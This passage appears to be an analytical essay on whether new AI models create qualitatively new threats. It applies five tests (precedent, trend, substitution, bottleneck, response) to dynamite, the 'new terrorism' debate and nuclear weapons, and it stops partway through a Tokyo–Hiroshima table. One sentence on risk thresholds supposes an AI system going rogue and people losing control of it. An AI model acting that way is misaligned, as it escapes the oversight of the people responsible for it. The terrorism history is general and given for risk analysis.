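# Do New Generations of AI Create Qualitatively New Threats?

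## What it means to call a threat qualitatively new

A threat is qualitatively new when it differs in kind from earlier dangers, either because it has no precedent or because defences that worked before fail against it. Sceptics usually reply that the danger is a relabelled risk, one already known, with the same causes, limits and remedies as before. The two sides have had this argument about nuclear weapons, terrorism and now artificial intelligence. The distinction matters for policy because a government can respond to an old danger by paying for more of what already works, such as police or border inspections, but more of the same may achieve nothing against a new one.

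The argument returns with each generation of AI models. A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "foundation models" for models that can power many different applications, and "frontier models" for the most capable of these. Its examples from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0, and all three companies have since released stronger models. "Generation" loosely means a round of such releases, since developers number their models as they please and no agreed measure marks where one generation ends. Because foundation models are general-purpose, a new generation tends to improve at programming, writing and scientific analysis together, and a developer cannot simply choose which harmful uses improve along with the useful ones. Outsiders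 have also had no chance to misuse a model when its developer decides whether to release it. Finding that last year's model created no qualitatively new threat therefore does little to settle whether this year's model does.

### Degree and kind

A threat changes in degree when it moves along a scale, for example by causing more deaths, costing less or reaching farther. A change in kind gives people a different sort of problem. The distinction is harder to draw in practice than in theory, because a large enough change in degree can produce a change in kind.

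A threat is qualitatively new when it overcomes a defence or natural limit that held before, even if the capability behind it grew steadily. If a town has a ten-metre wall, attackers with ladders of five, seven or nine metres cannot get over it. An eleven-metre ladder gets them over, so the town loses its protection all at once even though each ladder was only two metres longer than the last. A claim that some danger is "ten times worse" therefore does not by itself show a change of kind. The claimant still has to name the particular defence or limit that now fails.

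A threat can also differ in kind without being larger. In *Fear and Trembling* (1984), the political scientist David Rapoport compared three religious groups of earlier centuries with modern terrorists and found "differences of nature, not scale" between sacred and modern terror. Holy terrorists believe that a deity has fixed both their ends and their means, whereas modern terrorists choose their own political ends and whatever means they think suitable.

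### Two senses of "new"

In *How New Is the New Terrorism?*, the historian Isabelle Duyvesteyn (2004) distinguishes two meanings of "new". A phenomenon can be new because nobody has witnessed it before, as when astronomers find a star in a distant galaxy. It can also be new because people now understand something familiar differently, as with the theory of relativity or the idea that the earth is round. Writers who called terrorism new after the attacks of 11 September 2001 mostly meant the first sense. That claim is easier to refute, since a single good earlier case can disprove it.

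A new understanding of an old danger is valuable because it can point to new remedies. Cholera had killed people long before anyone traced it to drinking water, but after that discovery people knew to fix the wells. Relabelling a risk has no such benefit because it leaves the remedies unchanged.

Whichever sense a writer intends, the claim needs evidence, and Rapoport complained that writers seldom give any. He wrote that scholars of terrorism in the 1970s and early 1980s treated the statement that their subject was unique as clear in itself and as "the only evidence needed to establish the case". By his account, they characterised modern terrorism by the number of incidents, the amount of damage and the crossing of borders, then judged early groups irrelevant because they scored low on those measures. This left no early group that could count against the claim. Duyvesteyn makes the same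 point by opening with a passage about terrorism's "novel dimensions" that seems to describe 2001, then revealing that it dates from the early 1980s and describes the 1960s.

People can be just as lazy when they dismiss a danger. Rapoport recalls that the 1933 *Encyclopaedia of the Social Sciences* predicted that terrorism would come to interest only antiquarians, because modern technology had made society too complex for a few determined people to disturb. Forty years later, the conventional view was that modern technology had given such people powers they had never had before.

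### Five tests

Arguments about novelty tend to draw on the same few kinds of evidence, which this report groups into five tests. The tests come from separate literatures.

The *precedent test*, which comes from historical comparison, involves looking for the supposedly new feature in earlier cases. Duyvesteyn applies it to the claim that recent terrorists are unusual in working through loose networks, and finds that the anarchists of nineteenth-century Russia and France did so too. The test's weakness is that its result depends on how broadly one describes the feature. The sling is a precedent for any later weapon described only as "killing at a distance", but a narrow enough description would leave any weapon without a precedent. To use the test fairly, one has to settle on the description before looking for precedents.

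For the *trend test* one asks whether a change is larger than the earlier rate of progress predicts. The most explicit version is AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from a research group that wanted to know whether AI would advance in jumps. Its researchers pick a metric, work out how fast it was improving beforehand, and express any jump in years of progress at that earlier rate:

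size of jump = (progress since the last data point ÷ earlier progress per year) − years actually elapsed

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures a jump in a metric by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represents. In its example, a metric stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump represents 95 years of progress. The investigation calls a jump of more than ten years substantial and one of more than 100 years large. It reports ten events that clearly passed the 100-year mark on at least one metric, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. Large jumps do happen, but these counts don't show how often, because the researchers looked for technologies that people already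 suspected of producing them.

The result of the trend test depends heavily on the metric. A new cotton gin may sharply increase the amount of cotton cleaned per worker but barely change the cost of cotton. The test also measures only performance, so it doesn't show how much performance a new threat would require.

The *substitution test* checks whether the same actor could already do the same harm with existing tools and similar resources. If a library book explains how to pick a lock as well as a chatbot does, the chatbot adds little. The test comes from the analysis of marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline.

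Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) developed a procedure for assessing the marginal risk of open foundation models, which anyone may download and alter. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) lists its six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and considers the defences that exist without them. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models add risk, assesses how easily the added risk can be defended against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and Bommasani applied this procedure to earlier work on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found the research insufficient to say how large the marginal risk was. This does not show that the risk is small.

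An estimate of a new model's marginal risk can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1 per cent in a world with only search engines, 3 per cent with the AI models already on sale, and 3.5 per cent after a new model is added. The new model's marginal risk is 0.5 percentage points compared with the existing models and 2.5 points compared with search engines alone. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model, and critics worry that small increases in risk, each measured against a moving baseline, will hide a large total increase.

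Some dangers have no baseline for comparison. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that it creates, such as an AI system that goes rogue. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that its comparison with a world without language models does not apply neatly to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. A missing baseline does not prove that a threat is qualitatively new, since a purely imaginary danger would lack one too.

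The *bottleneck test* borrows a method from the study of weapons and crime, which is to break an act into the steps it requires and find the one that stops most people. A new capability matters far more if it removes that step than if it eases another. If a plot has five independent steps, four with a 90 per cent chance of success and one with a 1 per cent chance, it succeeds about 0.66 per cent of the time. Making one of the easy steps certain raises that figure to only 0.73 per cent, whereas giving the hard step a 50 per cent chance raises it to 33 per cent.

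In a summary on the website of Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Kapoor and Bommasani say their framework covers the entire pipeline through which harm comes about, including the parts where AI plays no role. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) had already concluded that some policy interventions work better at "choke points" further down the line than at the model. Rapoport makes a similar argument from history. His three religious groups, the Thugs, the Assassins and the Zealots-Sicarii, fought with the noose, the dagger and the sword, yet he judges each of them more durable and more destructive than any modern group up to his time. He concludes that technology cannot be the critical variable, and that the decisive factors are a group's purpose and organisation and the weak points of the society it attacks.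 This is good evidence about organisations that last for generations, but it bears less on what one person can do in an afternoon, where the effect of better tools would be expected to appear.

The final test, the *response test*, is whether existing defences and institutions can cope if someone scales them up, or whether something else must replace them. It adapts a criterion from the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) asked when the law should treat a technology as "exceptional". His answer was when its arrival in the mainstream requires "a systematic change to the law or legal institutions" to preserve, or if necessary displace, an existing balance of values. The railway qualifies because it arguably spread negligence through the law as a measure of liability. Radio also qualifies, since the United States created a separate commission for it in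 1927. Calo thought it too easy a standard that legislators had passed some new laws, because dozens of American states already had laws about robots. He thought it too strict to require that no existing legal system could govern the technology, as some early enthusiasts claimed of the internet. The judge Frank Easterbrook took the opposite view and compared the study of internet law to a course on "the law of the horse". Ordinary contract and injury law already covers people who sell horses and people who are kicked by them.

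Calo wrote about robots and courts, so applying his criterion to threats stretches it. He also looks for a technology's essential characteristics. In a reply, *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Jack Balkin argues that nobody can identify these apart from how people use the technology in their lives. If he is right, one has to repeat the response test as habits change.

The tests don't settle who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is thin. Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) reports that Andrew Grotto, Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci asked NIST, the American standards agency, to presume that AI risks extend the risks of older technology "unless proven otherwise". They did expect some exceptions. Security teams normally catalogue software flaws and patch them one by one, but the flaw in a machine-learning system may lie in the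 way it learned its task, and then there may be no separate fault to patch. The presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a risk is new, which Rapoport would presumably have welcomed. However, a new danger may not be proven until it has done damage.

### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and anarchists and other revolutionaries soon began using it. Duyvesteyn asks whether its invention also opened a new era in terrorism, given that attackers went on using dynamite and hand grenades against heads of state and other public figures. She asks this to challenge people who see a new era in every new weapon, but she does not work through the answer.

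On precedent, dynamite looks old. Killing rulers for a cause goes back to antiquity, and English conspirators had packed gunpowder under Parliament in 1605.

The result of the trend test depends on the metric. Dynamite is nitroglycerine soaked into an absorbent material, and chemists had known about nitroglycerine for twenty years when Nobel invented it. Dynamite had less explosive force per gram than the pure liquid, but it increased the force that a person could carry safely. If there was a jump, it was in that second metric.

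Other weapons were easier to substitute in an assassination than in a massacre. An anarchist killed President Carnot of France with a knife in 1894, and another killed President McKinley of the United States with a revolver in 1901, so a plotter who wanted to kill one particular man had cheap alternatives. Someone who wanted to kill a roomful of strangers or bring down part of a building had fewer, and gunpowder would work only in large quantities.

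The bottleneck for an assassin is having the will to kill and a way to get close to the target, and dynamite provided neither. A bomber who threw a charge still had to stand near the target, though a fuse could give him time to leave. A movement still had to find recruits and survive arrests. In Rapoport's view, these were the things that mattered.

The response is the hardest to judge. Britain passed an Explosive Substances Act in 1883, after bombings by Irish republicans, but a single statute falls short of Calo's standard. European governments came closer to an institutional change in 1898, when they met in Rome to coordinate their police against anarchists. But they met because Empress Elisabeth of Austria had been murdered, and her killer used a sharpened file. The governments were reacting to a movement that crossed borders, and dynamite alone probably would not have forced them to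 coordinate.

So the tests can disagree about a single weapon. An observer who relies on precedent will call dynamite an old danger, while one who considers its portable force and its use against crowds has grounds to call it new. Even if it is old, it can still do serious harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A small worsening of a common, familiar danger can outweigh a large worsening of a rare one. Duyvesteyn, who doubts every claim of novelty she examines, still writes that terrorists may turn to weapons of mass destruction and that people should be well aware of this.

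## The "new terrorism" debate

Writers have announced a new terrorism about once a generation. Duyvesteyn notes that people were already using the label at the start of the twentieth century, when nationalists were taking up political violence. In 1975 Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, subtitled an essay on international terrorism "A New Mode of Conflict". A 1986 book called *The New Terrorism* had a chapter on the Red Army Faction, a Marxist group in West Germany. *Questioning the Concept of 'New Terrorism'* (Spencer, 2006) cited that chapter in its account of the *old* terrorism, because the Red Army Faction had by then become a standard example of it.

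The label returned in the mid-1990s, after Islamist militants bombed the World Trade Center in New York in 1993 and a Japanese sect released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Many more people adopted it after 11 September 2001. It returned in 2014, when Islamic State seized large parts of Iraq and Syria and Chuck Hagel, the American defence secretary, described the group as beyond anything his government had seen. By then the reasons for using it had changed. In the 1990s writers called terrorists new because they had no state backing and no firm chain of command, whereas Islamic State alarmed officials because it collected taxes, governed cities and commanded an army.

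This history is a reason to distrust the label, but it can't show that any particular use is wrong. Each generation pointed to different features of different groups, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### The thesis of the 1990s

The version that scholars still debate took shape in the second half of the 1990s. Its best-known supporters were the historian Walter Laqueur, Bruce Hoffman and Ian Lesser of RAND, and Steven Simon and Daniel Benjamin, both former National Security Council staff members. They contrasted the terrorists of the 1990s with those active between the late 1960s and the late 1980s, who were mostly Marxists or nationalists. The older groups usually claimed their attacks publicly and made demands that a government could negotiate over, such as the release of prisoners. Simon and Benjamin reasoned that these groups kept casualties low because they wanted to negotiate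 with governments and eventually share power.

Supporters of the thesis claimed that the new terrorists worked in loose networks, had religious motives, wanted to kill as many people as possible, and were likely to use unconventional (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) weapons. They reasoned that cheap communication let terrorists organise without a headquarters and raise money without a government's help, so no sponsor could restrain them. Believers who thought they answered only to God had, in this view, no wider public to offend. Without a sponsor or a public to answer to, terrorists would have little reason to limit the killing, and the collapse of the Soviet Union had made weapons material and expertise easier to get.

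If this reasoning is right, what governments learned from the older groups is a poor guide to the new ones. Lesser wrote that the new terrorism made much of the earlier analysis obsolete, and Hoffman called for "a sea-change in our thinking about terrorism". Their critics were mostly academics. The political scientist Martha Crenshaw (2007), in *The Debate over 'New' vs. 'Old' Terrorism*, judged the thesis weak in both logic and evidence. Copeland (2001), in *Is the "New Terrorism" Really New?*, was milder, describing the changes as evolution rather than revolution.

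### Networks and amateurs

In this literature, a network is a set of more or less independent people or groups who share a purpose but have no central command. Its members can adapt quickly, and the police can't destroy it by arresting one leader. Simon and Benjamin described a mixed form, in which some cells communicate with a centre and others deal directly with each other.

Networked terrorism has precedents going back at least to the nineteenth-century anarchists, whom Duyvesteyn cited against the claim that it was new. *What's New About the New Terrorism and How Dangerous Is It?* (Tucker, 2001) found more precedents among the supposedly hierarchical groups of the 1970s. The Palestine Liberation Organization was an umbrella for factions with their own policies, and by some reports it had ties to as many as 21 outside organisations that it had trained or supplied. The Red Army Faction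 produced its second and third generations haphazardly. Osama bin Laden's role as a rich patron of loosely connected militants also had a precedent in the Italian publisher Giangiacomo Feltrinelli in the 1960s and early 1970s. Al-Qaeda was also less purely a network than the thesis suggested, since it had, as Spencer points out, a clear leadership and specialised units for finance, recruitment and public relations.

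Tucker also questions whether a network makes terrorists more dangerous. A group that gives its members freedom loses control over them, and one rash cell can harm the rest. In 1970 a single cell of the Quebec Liberation Front set back the whole movement by murdering a provincial minister, Pierre Laporte. Every contact between members also gives the police a chance to learn something. A new recruit turned in Ramzi Yousef, the organiser of the 1993 bombing in New York. The Basque group ETA instead centralised in 1974 to survive government repression.

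Amateurs have similar weaknesses. Their lack of a permanent organisation makes them hard to spot before an attack, but it also gives them little chance to train or learn from mistakes. Copeland recalled that the police caught the 1993 bombers after one of them went back for his deposit on the rental truck. He still thought there was a strong case that networks and amateurs were the future of terrorism, and that police forces were poorly organised to deal with them. The critics showed that this form of terrorism was old, but not that governments had found a reliable way to counter it.

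### Religion

The most striking figures suggesting a break with older terrorism concern religious groups. Spencer cites a count by Nadine Gurr and Benjamin Cole, who classed as religious two of 64 international terrorist organisations in 1980 (3 per cent) and 25 of 58 in 1995 (43 per cent). Hoffman added that religious terrorists were responsible for about a quarter of attacks but 60 per cent of deaths, which would make their average attack about four and a half times as deadly as other terrorists'.

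The critics replied that religion had been the usual justification for terror until the nineteenth century, as Rapoport had shown, so the 1990s brought a return to an older pattern. This showed that religious terrorism had precedents, but it was less help to officials in 1995. A government that had spent 25 years learning to bargain with secular hijackers could draw few practical lessons from the medieval Assassins, and when a danger returns after a century, the old defences against it may be gone.

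Duyvesteyn and Spencer also argue that the line between religious and political groups is artificial. Nearly all members of the Irish Republican Army were Catholics, the Algerian National Liberation Front was Muslim, and the Irgun, which fought the British in Palestine, was Jewish. But these examples show only that each group's members shared a religion. Rapoport's holy terrorists took their ends and means from God, and a Catholic doesn't do that just by fighting for a united Ireland. By that standard, the Irish Republican Army was secular despite its Catholic membership.

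Religious terrorists can have political aims that depend on public support. Al-Qaeda wanted American troops out of Saudi Arabia, the fall of several Arab governments and a caliphate. A group that hopes to govern people can't disgust all of them. In 1997 members of an Egyptian group, al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya, killed 58 tourists and four Egyptians at a temple in Luxor. According to Spencer, many radical Islamists condemned the attack and support for the group in Egypt fell dramatically. Tucker expected other militants to learn from such failures or die out. This weakens the claim that religious terrorists have no public support to lose, although a group may learn what its supporters will tolerate only after it has killed a great many people.

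Tucker's own survey of the 1990s gives the thesis some support. He counted nine attacks that injured more than 200 people, seven of which involved religious motives. In five of those seven, the attackers used ordinary bombs or guns and injured about as many people as secular groups had in the past. He concluded that the type of religion matters more than religion itself, and that apocalyptic sects are the ones to fear.

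### Mass killing

The critics cite attacks from the 1980s to dispute the claim that terrorists had only recently turned to mass killing. Truck bombs killed about 300 American and French servicemen in Beirut in 1983, a bomb on an Air India flight killed 329 people in 1985, and a bomb on a Pan Am flight killed 270 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. These attacks show that mass killing began before the supposed break. They are weaker evidence against a link between mass killing and religion, because Shiite militants bombed the barracks in Beirut and Sikh militants bombed the Air India flight. Libyan state agents carried out the Lockerbie bombing. The 1980 bombing of Bologna railway station, in which neo-fascists killed 85 people, is a better counterexample.

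Individual attacks can't settle whether terrorism in general became deadlier. Spencer addresses that question with yearly figures for international terrorism from two linked databases. RAND and the University of St Andrews maintained the first up to 1997, and its successor begins in 1998. The figures are grouped by period below.

| Period | Incidents | Deaths | Deaths per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
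| 1968–79 | 2,427 | 1,625 | 0.67 |
| 1980–89 | 3,484 | 4,076 | 1.17 |
| 1990–94 | 1,585 | 1,500 | 0.95 |
| 1995–99 | 988 | 1,616 | 1.64 |
| 2000–04 | 1,209 | 5,307 | 4.39 |
| 2000–04 without 2001 | 1,004 | 2,122 | 2.11 |

The table partly supports both sides. Deaths per incident were higher in the late 1990s than in any earlier period it covers, as supporters of the thesis said. But they had already risen by three quarters between the 1970s and the 1980s, and extending that trend in a straight line gives about 1.7 for the late 1990s, slightly more than the actual figure. Total deaths were also lower in the 1990s than in the 1980s. Deaths per incident rose in the late 1990s largely because the number of incidents fell by more than a third.

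The trend test gives a different result for the next five years. The same line predicts 2.0 for 2000–04, which is close to the actual figure of 2.11 without 2001. With 2001 included, the figure is 4.39, which by AI Impacts' measure is a jump of more than 50 years of progress, nearly all of it due to the September 11 attacks. The exact number of years means little, because a trend based on two points is crude and the change of database in 1998 may account for some of the rise. The difference between the two rows for 2000–04 matters more, because it shows how much one attack can dominate an average.

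Tucker found the same problem in US State Department figures, which run to 1999. Deaths per incident tripled between the early and the late 1970s and then rose slowly. Deaths and injuries together rose from 2.6 to 10.7 per incident in the late 1990s, mostly because of three attacks, in Tokyo, Colombo and Nairobi, which made up 0.17 per cent of the incidents and caused 67 per cent of the casualties. Without those attacks, the rise would have been to 3.7. Tucker therefore doubted that there was a trend, and warned that one lethal year may not mark the start of one.

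Removing the three worst attacks from the data is a sensible caution because it makes the average steadier, but it also removes much of what worried Laqueur and Hoffman. They feared that a few groups would kill on an unprecedented scale, and the median attack is little evidence of whether they were right.

The critics also had other explanations for the rise. Spencer points to better explosives and timers, and to airport security and guarded embassies, which pushed attackers from hijacking and hostage-taking towards bombing. Duyvesteyn adds that terrorists must strike harder each time to hold the same attention. According to a Wilson Center summary of a talk by Crenshaw, earlier terrorists may have shown restraint partly because their weapons were limited. If so, the will to kill was older than supporters of the thesis thought, but the danger was still growing. Governments have to prepare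 for what attackers can now do, whether it was their intentions or their equipment that changed.

### Unconventional weapons

Hoffman argued in 1998 that many of the practical and moral constraints on terrorists' use of unconventional weapons were eroding, but his own database showed little sign of this. Copeland reports that fewer than 60 of its about 8,000 incidents since 1968, or less than 1 per cent, involved any plan or attempt to use such weapons.

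Those few cases also supplied precedents. Spencer lists a 1972 plot to poison the water supplies of Chicago and other cities, and the 1984 poisoning of about 750 people in Oregon by followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who contaminated salad bars with salmonella. The Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, attacked an army camp with chlorine gas in 1990. Tucker cites a survey of 54 confirmed, probable or possible uses of biological agents since 1900. Most of the culprits were ordinary criminals, and only two of the cases had any religious connection.

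Duyvesteyn, writing after the anthrax letters of 2001, counted only those letters and the Tokyo gas attack as real examples and said that two cases do not form a trend. The other critics, however, conceded the most on this claim. Tucker concluded that a greater likelihood of unconventional attack was the one new thing about the new terrorism, and Copeland called it perhaps the strongest argument on the other side. Their reasons concerned access to technology and motive, since the record of past attacks could hardly have persuaded them. Jenkins had already described how analysts can go wrong here. They find a vulnerability, imagine an enemy who would exploit it, and slide from saying that something could happen to saying that it may.

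### Degree and combination

Some supporters of the thesis answered the critics by saying that the novelty was a matter of degree. Peter Neumann's *Old and New Terrorism* (2009) treats the two types as ends of a range, so that one group can be newer than another even if no date separates old terrorism from new. In *The 'New Terrorism' and its Critics*, Kurtulus (2011) accused the critics of attacking a straw man and of using a notion of "new" too rudimentary to detect social change. He argued that left-wing and nationalist groups had political reasons to keep a central command and to choose their victims, and that newer groups lacked those reasons. He added that the newer groups openly declared their intention to organise in networks and to kill civilians indiscriminately.

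Kurtulus has a point about the notion of "new". A single anarchist network disproves the claim that terrorists never used networks before, but it doesn't bear on the claim that most terrorists now use them, which is about how common networks are. Much of the critics' evidence consists of single cases like this.

Declared intentions are also good evidence, within limits. In 1998 bin Laden publicly called on Muslims to kill Americans, including civilians, whereas older groups had often apologised when bystanders died. But people who advocate networks may do so because they are too weak to organise in other ways. Tucker quotes Louis Beam, an American white supremacist who promoted "leaderless resistance", a system of small cells with no contact between them. Beam called it "a child of necessity", because the authorities had made other forms of organisation unworkable.

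The other defence was that each feature might be old while the combination was new. Duyvesteyn had already dealt with this argument in 2004. She questioned how strong a claim about all the features together could be if even one of them was doubtful. She thought that people who argued from the combination had al-Qaeda in mind and left out other cases. Such a claim, she said, needs rigorous empirical tests, which nobody had carried out systematically.

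Her question about a doubtful feature is the weakest part of this answer, because old parts can make something new, as they did in dynamite. Her demand for systematic tests is much stronger. Four features that a group may have or lack give 16 combinations, and anyone choosing the features after a shocking attack can easily pick four that no earlier group combined. The claim is worth making only if it means that the features reinforce each other, so that groups with all four do more harm than groups with two or three.

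None of the leading examples shows all four traits. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway, was religious, killed indiscriminately and used nerve gas, but its guru ran it as a strict hierarchy. Timothy McVeigh, who blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, used a fertiliser bomb and had a grievance against the American government. Yousef's group in New York was loosely organised and wanted to kill many people, but according to Tucker, Yousef later said that he hadn't had enough money to buy the cyanide for a chemical attack. Al-Qaeda comes closest, but it carried out its largest attack with knives and airliners. Spencer therefore has good grounds for objecting to one label for all of them.

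The critics need systematic evidence too. Duyvesteyn's article also relies on chosen examples, which she acknowledged by calling her conclusions preliminary and asking historians for a structured study of terrorism across two centuries. Until someone does that study, neither the combination argument nor the claim that nothing important changed is proven.

### Predictions and events

Aum Shinrikyo was the best evidence for the thesis, and it had advantages that few terrorists will ever have. It had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and assets that outsiders estimated in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Its legal status as a religious body made the Japanese police slow to interfere, so members could work on weapons for years in buildings they owned.

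Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. From 1990, members tried to make botulinum toxin and sprayed the product from vehicles, with no known victims. In 1993 they pumped a suspension of anthrax bacteria from a rooftop in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and scientists later found that the sect had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

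The sect had more success with sarin, a nerve agent, which it used to kill seven people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. On 20 March 1995 five members carried bags of hastily made, impure sarin onto Tokyo subway trains and punctured them with sharpened umbrellas. Tucker gives 12 dead and 5,500 casualties, many of whom went to hospital frightened but barely exposed. A month later McVeigh's truck bomb, made from fertiliser and fuel, killed 168 people.

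The bottleneck test explains why Aum Shinrikyo's attacks did less harm than the sect intended. Laqueur and Hoffman had concentrated on motive, and Aum's was as strong as any group's could be. The sect also had money, time and laboratories, but it could not make a working biological agent or spread a chemical one efficiently. Those steps limited the harm. Whether AI systems now make them easier is a separate dispute. Tucker suggested that the paranoia and blind obedience that draw a sect to such weapons may also make it worse at the engineering.

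On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people. Hoffman and Laqueur had warned in the 1990s that religious terrorists would kill on a far greater scale, and the attack confirmed their forecast. Spencer objects that one attack is a poor basis for a concept, but Hoffman and Laqueur made their forecast before it happened. The attack counts against Tucker, who argued in an article whose figures stop at 1999 that a coordinated series of mass-casualty attacks in an advanced industrial country would very likely be impossible without state support. However, the Taliban government in Afghanistan gave al-Qaeda sanctuary, which partly supports his argument.

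The September 11 attacks gave less support to the other three claims. Copeland noted that the hijackers used old methods and only simple weapons against symbolic targets. Al-Qaeda's leaders chose the pilots and paid for the operation, so the hijackers were hardly self-directed amateurs. Religion alone cannot explain the attacks, because bin Laden also made political demands.

Yet the method was qualitatively new, because a defence that had worked before now failed. Airlines had trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers, since hijackers nearly always wanted to land and negotiate. Cooperation had saved many lives, but on 11 September it let the attackers take control of the aircraft. An earlier hijacking had given some warning. In December 1994, Algerian militants seized an Air France airliner, and French officials believed that they meant to crash it in Paris. But a threat can stop being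 new once people understand it. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and airlines soon fitted reinforced cockpit doors, which were much of the remedy.

Unconventional attacks since then have gone much as the critics expected. Anthrax letters killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001, and the FBI eventually blamed a scientist at a US government biodefence laboratory. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2007, but the explosions killed most of the victims. Islamic State fired shells filled with mustard agent in Iraq and Syria, which it could do because it controlled cities, with their laboratories and workshops, for several years. None of these attacks is known to have killed as many people as McVeigh's bomb, and no terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon. This is only 25 years of evidence about rare events,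 but it counts against Hoffman's belief that the constraints were already weakening in the 1990s.

Religious violence did keep growing. In the mid-2010s terrorists killed roughly 30,000 people a year, and Islamic State, Boko Haram and the Taliban caused a large share of those deaths. These groups were fighting civil wars and holding territory, so they hardly resembled the small, stateless networks that Simon and Benjamin had described. The lone attackers who drove trucks into crowds in Europe fit that description better. In 2016 one of them killed 86 people in Nice without using a sophisticated weapon.

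### What the label did to policy

After the attacks, supporters of the thesis charged that the American government had failed to prevent them because it had not recognised a new danger in the 1990s. Crenshaw (2008), in *New vs. Old Terrorism*, finds this charge in, among other places, the 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, which has a chapter titled "The Foundation of the New Terrorism". The commissioners thought that the most important failure had been one of imagination. They believed senior officials had never settled whether al-Qaeda was an especially vicious form of the terrorism they had lived with for decades or something radically new. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, was still complaining that the government had not decided how much al-Qaeda mattered.

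This is the clearest case on record of harm caused by officials' uncertainty about whether a threat was new. But officials in Washington did use the label. Copeland shows that federal spending on counter-terrorism rose from $5.7 billion in 1996 to $10 billion in 2000, and that agencies used the language of the thesis in their budget requests. The FBI cited a trend towards "less frequent but more destructive attacks". Spending on bioterrorism at the health department grew from $7 million to more than $200 million. The National Guard spent $52 million on ten teams to respond to chemical and biological attacks, although states and cities already had more than 600 teams for hazardous materials. The government had accepted much of the thesis and had put money into the part about chemical and biological attacks, which later events supported least.

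Copeland thought these budgets helped explain why the thesis was so popular. Any agency fighting the new threat could expect a larger mission and more money, and analysts who advised the agencies had reason to argue for the thesis. He took care not to accuse anyone of dishonesty. An incentive to believe something doesn't make it false, and Hoffman's forecast of far deadlier attacks came true even though it suited RAND's customers. Such incentives are a reason to check the evidence more closely, as Copeland did.

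Spencer argued that the distinction between old and new terrorism is dangerous because governments can use it to justify rushed and restrictive measures that nobody has debated, monitored or shown to be necessary. His two examples are the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the British police policy of shooting to kill suspected suicide bombers. Supporters of the invasion defended it partly as a way to keep unconventional weapons from terrorists, but Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. Police chiefs drew up the shoot-to-kill policy after 11 September 2001, but it became widely known only after the London bombings of July 2005. Later that month, officers shot dead an innocent Brazilian electrician on an underground train after mistaking him for a bomber.

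The Iraq example is more convincing than the policing example, although governments had several motives for that war and the label was at most one influence. Spencer himself shows that suicide bombing was old, since the Tamil Tigers carried out 168 of the 270 suicide attacks recorded between 1980 and 2000, but it was new to the police in London. Their usual method of challenging and arresting a suspect might give a bomber time to detonate, so they needed a new procedure whatever historians called the threat. They also needed public debate to include scrutiny of how they would identify a bomber.

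He also worried that attention to new terrorism would lead governments to neglect the kinds that were out of the news. In 2011 a Norwegian right-wing extremist killed 77 people with a fertiliser bomb and guns, while most Western security services were concentrating on Islamists.

### "New wars"

Duyvesteyn points out that scholars of war had a similar argument in the same years. In *New and Old Wars* (1999), Mary Kaldor argued that conflicts such as the one in Bosnia differed from earlier wars because the fighters mobilised people around ethnic or religious identity, deliberately attacked civilians, and lived off plunder, smuggling and foreign money. Stathis Kalyvas replied in *"New" and "Old" Civil Wars* (2001) that people who drew the contrast had relied on patchy reports from current wars and overlooked historians' work on earlier ones, in which looting and atrocities against civilians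 were also common. Kaldor later answered that the word "new" was meant to direct research and policy, since diplomats and armies trained for wars between states kept misreading these conflicts. Her defence shifts the claim from the precedent test to the response test, so a critic would have to show that the old methods of making peace still worked.

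## Nuclear weapons: a claim of novelty that largely held

Most historians and strategists accept that the atomic bomb was a qualitatively new threat, so it shows what the evidence looks like when such a claim is right. The claim still had sceptics from the start. In the autumn of 1945, some US Army Air Forces officers told reporters that ordinary bombers could have done the damage at Hiroshima in two days of routine raids. They were roughly right about the damage, but this did not mean that the bomb was just a larger version of existing weapons.

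### Tokyo and Hiroshima

On the night of 9 March 1945, American B-29 bombers flew low over Tokyo and dropped incendiaries on its most crowded districts. On 6 August a single B-29 dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. An official American report, *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, compares the two attacks with the average raid on a Japanese city.

| | Tokyo | Hiroshima | Average of 93 city raids |
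|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-carrying planes | 279 | 1 | 173 |
| Bomb load | 1,667 tons | 1 atomic bomb | 1,129 tons |
| Square miles destroyed | 15.8 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
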